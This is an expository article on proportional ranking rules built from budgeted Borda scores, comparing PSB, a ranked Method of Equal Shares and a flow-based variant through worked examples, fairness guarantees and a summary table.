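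A higher group guarantee isn't always better, either. With many candidates, a list in random order would agree with nearly every input ranking on close to half of the pairs, so it would beat every figure under 50 percent in the table. But a traveller who puts 90 percent of the weight on price doesn't want a list that agrees with the price ranking on only half of the pairs. The group guarantee is a useful check that PSB doesn't neglect large blocs of varied voters, but the argument that PSB is proportional depends on the stronger guarantee for single rankings.

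### How much room is left

For the whole electorate, one half is the right limit when there are many candidates, because opposite rankings rule out anything higher. The exact worst case for a small number of candidates is unknown. With three candidates, the average bound alone guarantees (3 + 0.5)/3, or about 1.17 pairs, and the example above reaches 1.41, so the minimum lies between these values.

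For smaller groups, even the main term of the best possible guarantee is unknown. If two rankings are opposite and the lighter one has share s, PSB gives it about a share s of the pairs, so no guarantee for groups with up to half the weight can be higher than that. The sharper bound guarantees s/2. I know of no profile with many candidates in which PSB gives a group as little as s/2, and a proof that uses more than the average score might close the gap between s/2 and s.

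## Choosing between the budgeted Borda rules

PSB protects single rankings, but its guarantees for groups of rankings are weak. Lederer describes two other rules that combine Borda scores with budgets. One adapts a rule from participatory budgeting and stays closer to the ordinary Borda order near the top of the list. The other gives groups of rankings a guarantee that PSB lacks.

### The Method of Equal Shares

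Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron introduced the Method of Equal Shares for participatory budgeting in 2021. It notionally divides the public budget equally among the voters. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) describes the rest of the method as a simulation in which voters form coalitions to buy projects.

At a price of ρ per unit of utility, each supporter of a project pays ρ times their utility for it, or all their remaining money if that is less. The project's price is the lowest ρ at which these payments cover its cost. The method repeatedly buys the project with the lowest price, and stops when no project's supporters can afford it.

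*Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) gives an example with three voters and a budget of 6, so each voter starts with 2.

| Project | Cost | Voter 1's utility | Voter 2's utility | Voter 3's utility | Price at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Q | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| R | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3/2 |

Q is cheapest, so it is bought first, with voters 2 and 3 paying 1 each. P comes next, with voter 1 paying 4/3 and voter 2 paying 2/3. Voters 1, 2 and 3 now have 2/3, 1/3 and 1 left, respectively. R's supporters have 5/3 between them and S's have 4/3. Neither group can afford its candidate, so the method stops with a third of the budget unspent.

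*Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024) reports that the Method of Equal Shares spends only 45 percent of the budget on average in real elections. According to *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023), the method nearly always needs a second procedure to complete the selection. One such procedure repeatedly raises every voter's starting money by one unit and reruns the method until the selected projects cost more than the real budget.

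### A version for rankings

A ranking can't leave places empty, so the method needs some changes. Lederer's Ranked Method of Equal Shares works as follows:

1. Give each ranking a budget equal to its weight times m(m−1)/2, as under PSB.
2. When k candidates remain, the next place costs k−1. For each candidate, find the lowest ρ at which the rankings' payments cover this cost. A ranking that gives the candidate u points pays the smallest of ρ × its starting budget × u, the money it has left, and u.
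3. Place the candidate with the lowest ρ, collect the payments, and repeat until two candidates remain.
4. Compare the last two by majority vote, using the remaining budgets as weights.

The starting budget appears in the first amount because a ranking with a large weight stands for many identical voters, who each pay ρ × u. The third amount keeps a ranking from paying more than it gains. Suppose the ranking ABCDEF starts with 11.75 units and its reverse with 3.25. The first ranking pays 5 for A and 4 for B, which leaves it 2.75. It can't afford C, which costs 3 and has no other supporter. D would then be the cheapest candidate, and without the cap the first ranking would pay 2.64 for it while gaining only two pairs.

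Lederer proves that while at least three candidates remain, the rankings always have enough budget for one of them. The rule is also rank-priceable, so it gives each individual ranking its proportional share of the pairs.

While at least four candidates remain, PSB also picks the candidate with the lowest price, but it uses each ranking's current budget instead of its starting budget. A ranking that has spent half its budget therefore has half its original weight under PSB, whereas under the equal-shares variant it keeps its full weight until its budget runs short.

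The five-candidate profile with 60 percent of the weight on ABCDE and 40 percent on DEACB shows the effect:

| Place | Placed | Price ρ | Paid by 60% ranking | Paid by 40% ranking | Budgets left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1/8 | 3 | 1 | 3 and 3 |
| 2 | B | 1/6 | 3 | 0 | 0 and 3 |
| 3 | D | 1/4 | 0 | 2 | 0 and 1 |
| 4 | E | majority vote | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| 5 | C | | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

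The output is A, B, D, E, C, or x1, x2, x4, x5, x3 in Lederer's notation. It agrees with the heavier ranking on 8 pairs and the lighter one on 5, compared with 7 and 6 under PSB. After the first round both rankings have 3 units left, so PSB weights them equally and places D second. The equal-shares variant still weights them 6 to 4, which ties B and D for second place, and the tie-break picks B. If the tie-break picked D, the output would be the same as PSB's.

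### How closely it follows the Borda order

For the first quarter of the places, rounded down, the budgets have no effect on the equal-shares variant. It places the Borda winner, deletes that candidate, recounts with the original weights, and repeats. A winner's score is never below average, which keeps the price at or below 2/M, where M = m(m−1)/2 is the number of pairs. A ranking's budget therefore can't run out before the ranking has agreed with the output on half of all pairs. The first quarter of the places decides only about 7/16 of the pairs, because the other three quarters of the candidates have about 9/16 of the pairs among themselves.

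In these opening rounds, the output agrees with the electorate on at least half of the pairs on average. For the remaining 9/16 of the pairs, Lederer has only a weaker bound, a quarter of (9/16)². With many candidates, the average agreement is therefore at least about

1/2 × 7/16 + 1/4 × (9/16)² = 305/1024

of all pairs, or 30 percent. A small improvement is possible, because the argument for the opening rounds works until half of the pairs are decided. That happens after about 29 percent of the places, and raises the guarantee to 5/16, or 31 percent.

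Lederer presents the equal-shares variant as more utilitarian than PSB, for which he proves a bound of 25 percent. The sharper argument in the previous section raises that bound to close to half of all pairs when there are many candidates. That argument compares payments with current budgets, so it doesn't carry over to the equal-shares variant. The proven guarantees therefore don't show which rule usually has higher average agreement. The better reason to choose the equal-shares variant is that its top places follow the ordinary sequential Borda order.

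### When a group pays too much together

Neither rule fully protects groups. Lederer's condition for groups is strong proportional justified representation (sPJR). If a set of rankings has a combined share s of the weight, at least sM of the output's pairs, rounded down, must each be ordered the same way in at least one of those rankings.

For example, suppose ABCDE has 50 percent of the weight, DEABC has 40 and EDCBA has 10. The output A, C, E, D, B agrees with them on 6, 4 and 4 of the ten pairs respectively, so each ranking gets at least its own share. But the first two together have 90 percent of the weight, which entitles them to 9 pairs that at least one of them agrees with. They get only 8, because both put B above C and D above E, and the output reverses these two pairs. The output A, D, E, B, C satisfies sPJR.

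Lederer's example against PSB and the equal-shares variant has 25 candidates: y, four candidates called x, and twenty called z.

| Combined weight | Rankings |
|---|---|
| 90%, in four equal parts | The x candidates in a cycle, then y, then z1 to z20 |
| 10%, in four equal parts | y, then z20 to z1, then the x candidates in the reverse cycle |

There are 300 pairs, so the large bloc is entitled to 270. In the first round, y and all the x candidates tie on 6,120 points. Suppose the tie-break picks y. The place costs 24, and the bloc contributes 5,400 of y's points, so it pays 24 × 5,400/6,120, or about 21.2. But its members all rank y below the x candidates, so they gain only the 20 pairs that put y above a z. Each of the bloc's four rankings pays only about 5.3 for these 20 pairs, but together they pay more than 20. With suitable tie-breaking in later rounds, the bloc ends with 269 pairs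 under both rules, one short of its entitlement.

The current version of Lederer's paper has a 26-candidate example in which y wins the first round outright, and PSB gives a bloc 292 pairs instead of 293. A shortfall of one pair would hardly matter here, but these examples don't show how large the shortfall can get.

sPJR has a weakness of its own. It credits a group with every pair that any member supports, so two opposite rankings automatically get all the pairs, even if the output ignores one of them. It is much more useful for groups that nearly agree. If the members disagree among themselves on only d pairs, each member must agree with the output on at least the group's entitlement minus d. In the previous section's ten-candidate example, PSB's group formula guaranteed an average of only about 3.2 pairs to a group due 13. Under sPJR, if that group's ballots conflict on three pairs, every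 member gets at least 10.

### Paying for pairs

To prevent a group from overpaying, Lederer charges for each pair separately. An output is pair-priceable if the rankings can pay for its pairs under four conditions:

1. A ranking pays only for pairs on which it agrees with the output.
2. It pays no more in total than its starting budget.
3. Each pair receives at most 1 unit.
4. The payments total more than M−1.

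In the 25-candidate example, the bloc could then pay at most 20 for putting y first. More generally, a group can't spend more than the number of output pairs that its members support. If that number were at least 1 below the group's budget of sM, the group would have at least 1 unit left, which would violate the fourth condition. Pair-priceability therefore implies sPJR.

Lederer proves only this direction, but the converse also holds. We can model payments as a flow from the rankings to the pairs they support. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest possible flow equals the capacity of the narrowest bottleneck. If the flow can't exceed M−1, the bottleneck identifies a group whose budget is at least 1 unit larger than the number of pairs it supports, which violates sPJR. The two conditions are therefore equivalent, and a single flow calculation can check any output for every group at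 once.

A pair-priceable output always exists. Lederer's earlier draft proves this with a lemma from the metric distortion literature, which Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah used for their rule with a distortion of 3. Lederer then gives a simpler rule based on Borda scores.

### The Flow-adjusting Borda rule

The Flow-adjusting Borda rule starts with the same budgets as PSB and also places the candidate with the highest budget-weighted Borda score in each round. Only the payments differ. To calculate them when candidate x wins a round, build a network with the following pipes:

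- From a source to each ranking, with capacity equal to the ranking's remaining budget.
- From each ranking to every remaining candidate it places below x, with unlimited capacity.
- From each of those candidates to a drain, with capacity 1.

The flow into a candidate y is the money spent on putting x above y. The rule sends as much money as possible through the network, and each ranking's payment is the amount that flows through it. If several flows carry this maximum, the rule picks one that minimizes the largest ratio of a ranking's payment to the product of its current budget and the points it gives x. The payments then equal PSB's whenever the network allows it.

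In Lederer's example with five candidates, A, B and C tie on 26 points in the first round, and the tie-break picks A:

| Weight | Ranking, best to worst | Budget | Candidates below A | Paid under PSB | Paid under the flow rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | B, C, A, D, E | 3.5 | D, E | 1.08 | 1 |
| 35% | C, B, A, D, E | 3.5 | D, E | 1.08 | 1 |
| 15% | A, D, E, B, C | 1.5 | B, C, D, E | 0.92 | 1 |
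| 15% | A, D, E, C, B | 1.5 | B, C, D, E | 0.92 | 1 |

The two heavier rankings place A above only D and E, so the network allows at most 2 units in total to come from their budgets, while PSB takes 2.15. The units for placing A above B and C must all come from the two lighter rankings.

B comes second under both rules, but they differ on third place. The heavier rankings rank C above D, and the lighter ones do the reverse. Under PSB, D wins by 4.02 points to 3.97, because the heavier rankings have slightly too little budget left. Under the flow rule, C wins by 4.23 to 3.88. PSB therefore returns A, B, D, C, E, and the flow rule returns A, B, C, D, E. The heavier rankings are due 7 pairs in total. PSB gives them 7, and the flow rule gives them 8.

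While at least four candidates remain, the network always carries the full cost of the place. Otherwise, for some set of z rivals, the rankings that put the winner above at least one of them would have less than z units in total. Almost all the money would then belong to rankings that put the winner below every rival in the set. Lederer shows that one of those rivals would have a higher Borda score than the winner, which is impossible. At most 3/4 of a unit remains at the end, so the rule is pair-priceable and satisfies sPJR. It also has the same guarantee as PSB for a group's average agreement.

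### Comparing the rules

In this table, plain Borda means sorting the candidates by a single weighted count. The average agreement figures are shares of all pairs for the whole electorate when there are many candidates.

| | Plain Borda | PSB | Equal-shares variant | Flow variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional for single rankings | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proportional for groups (sPJR) | No | No | No | Yes |
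| Lederer's guarantee of average agreement | – | 1/4 | 305/1024 | 1/4 |
| Best guarantee derived here | None above 1/3 | Close to 1/2 | 5/16 | Close to 1/2 |
| Pareto efficient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement with the 60% and 40% rankings | 8 and 5 | 7 and 6 | 8 and 5 | 7 and 6 |
| Work for each place | None after the first count | One count and a division of the cost | A price for every candidate | One count and a flow problem |
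| Ease of explanation | Easy | Fairly easy | Harder | Hardest |

The low figure for plain Borda comes from a cycle of m rankings, made by starting with 1, 2, ..., m and repeatedly moving the top candidate to the bottom. If these rankings have equal weight, all the candidates tie, so adding a tiny weight to the ranking m, ..., 2, 1 makes plain Borda return that ranking, which agrees with the electorate on only about a third of the pairs on average. Recounting the remaining candidates with the original weights after each placement avoids this. Each winner then has at least the average score among the remaining candidates, so the final ranking agrees with the electorate on at least half of the pairs on average.

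The flow variant is Pareto efficient because nobody can pay for a pair that contradicts a unanimous preference, so a ranking containing such a pair would leave at least 1 unit unspent. Lederer doesn't discuss this property for the equal-shares variant, but it holds there too. If every voter ranks x above y, no voter pays less for x than for y at the same price. While at least three candidates remain, the voters together have more money than the next place costs, so some voter with money to spare pays more for x than for y. This makes x strictly cheaper, so the rule places x before y. If only x and y remain, x wins the final vote unanimously.

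For a website or a committee, PSB is probably the best default, since a spreadsheet can run it and a user can follow where the weight went. An organiser who also cares about groups can check PSB's output with the flow calculation for pairs, and use the Flow-adjusting Borda rule if the output fails. They should announce this procedure in advance. The equal-shares variant suits an organiser who wants the first places to reflect the overall Borda order and smaller rankings to influence the places further down.

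### Protecting the top of the list

The main limitation of all three budgeted rules is that they count every pair equally, although the top places often matter most. PSB has a mirror image that fills the list from the bottom up, giving points for every candidate ranked above, and Lederer notes that it has the same proportionality guarantees. With ABC at 51 percent and CBA at 49, PSB returns A, C, B, while the mirror image returns B, A, C. Because both rules have the same guarantees, an organiser can't use them to decide whether B, the compromise candidate, should be first or last.

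One response, which Lederer leaves to future work, is to give more value to pairs near the top. Aziz, Lederer and Sharara do this with the place weights described earlier. Another response is to require fairness in the first k places, for every k. In 2025 Haris Aziz and four coauthors designed committee rules that can do this, using a condition called proportionality for solid coalitions. If a group has at least a share j/k of the weight and all its rankings put the same set of candidates above all others, the first k places must include at least j candidates from that set, or the whole set if it has fewer than j.

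This condition and proportionality over pairs are independent. Take ABCDEF with 60 percent of the weight and its reverse with 40:

| Output | Agreement (9 and 6 pairs required) | Fair for every opening stretch? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, F, E, D, C | 9 and 6 | No |
| A, B, F, C, E, D | 11 and 4 | Yes |
| A, F, B, E, C, D (PSB) | 9 and 6 | Yes |

The first output is unfair at length five, because its top five places should include three of the heavier ranking's favourites, A, B and C, but include only two. The second output is fair at every length but agrees with the lighter ranking on too few pairs.

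PSB satisfies both conditions in this example, but not in every case. Suppose 52 percent of the weight is on ABCD and 48 percent on BCDA. PSB places B first, which leaves the two rankings with 1.86 and 1.14 units. C then beats A by 4.14 points to 3.72, and the output is B, C, A, D. This agrees with the heavier ranking on 4 of the 6 pairs, one more than its weight requires. But a ranking with more than half the weight should also have its favourite in the first two places, and A is third. The committee rules of Aziz and his coauthors would prevent this, but they guarantee only an approximate version of proportionality over pairs.

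The choice is easier if an organiser can publish several lists. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) studies how to condense many rankings into a few. One of its conditions is that if a certain share of voters prefers one candidate to another, roughly the same share of the output lists should rank them in that order. Another is that candidates who often appear in prominent places on the ballots should have a proportional presence in those places across the lists. With the 60/40 hotel weights, for instance, a website could show three lists sorted by price and two by rating. The cheapest hotel would then come first on three lists and the best-rated on two, whereas a single list could put only one of them first.
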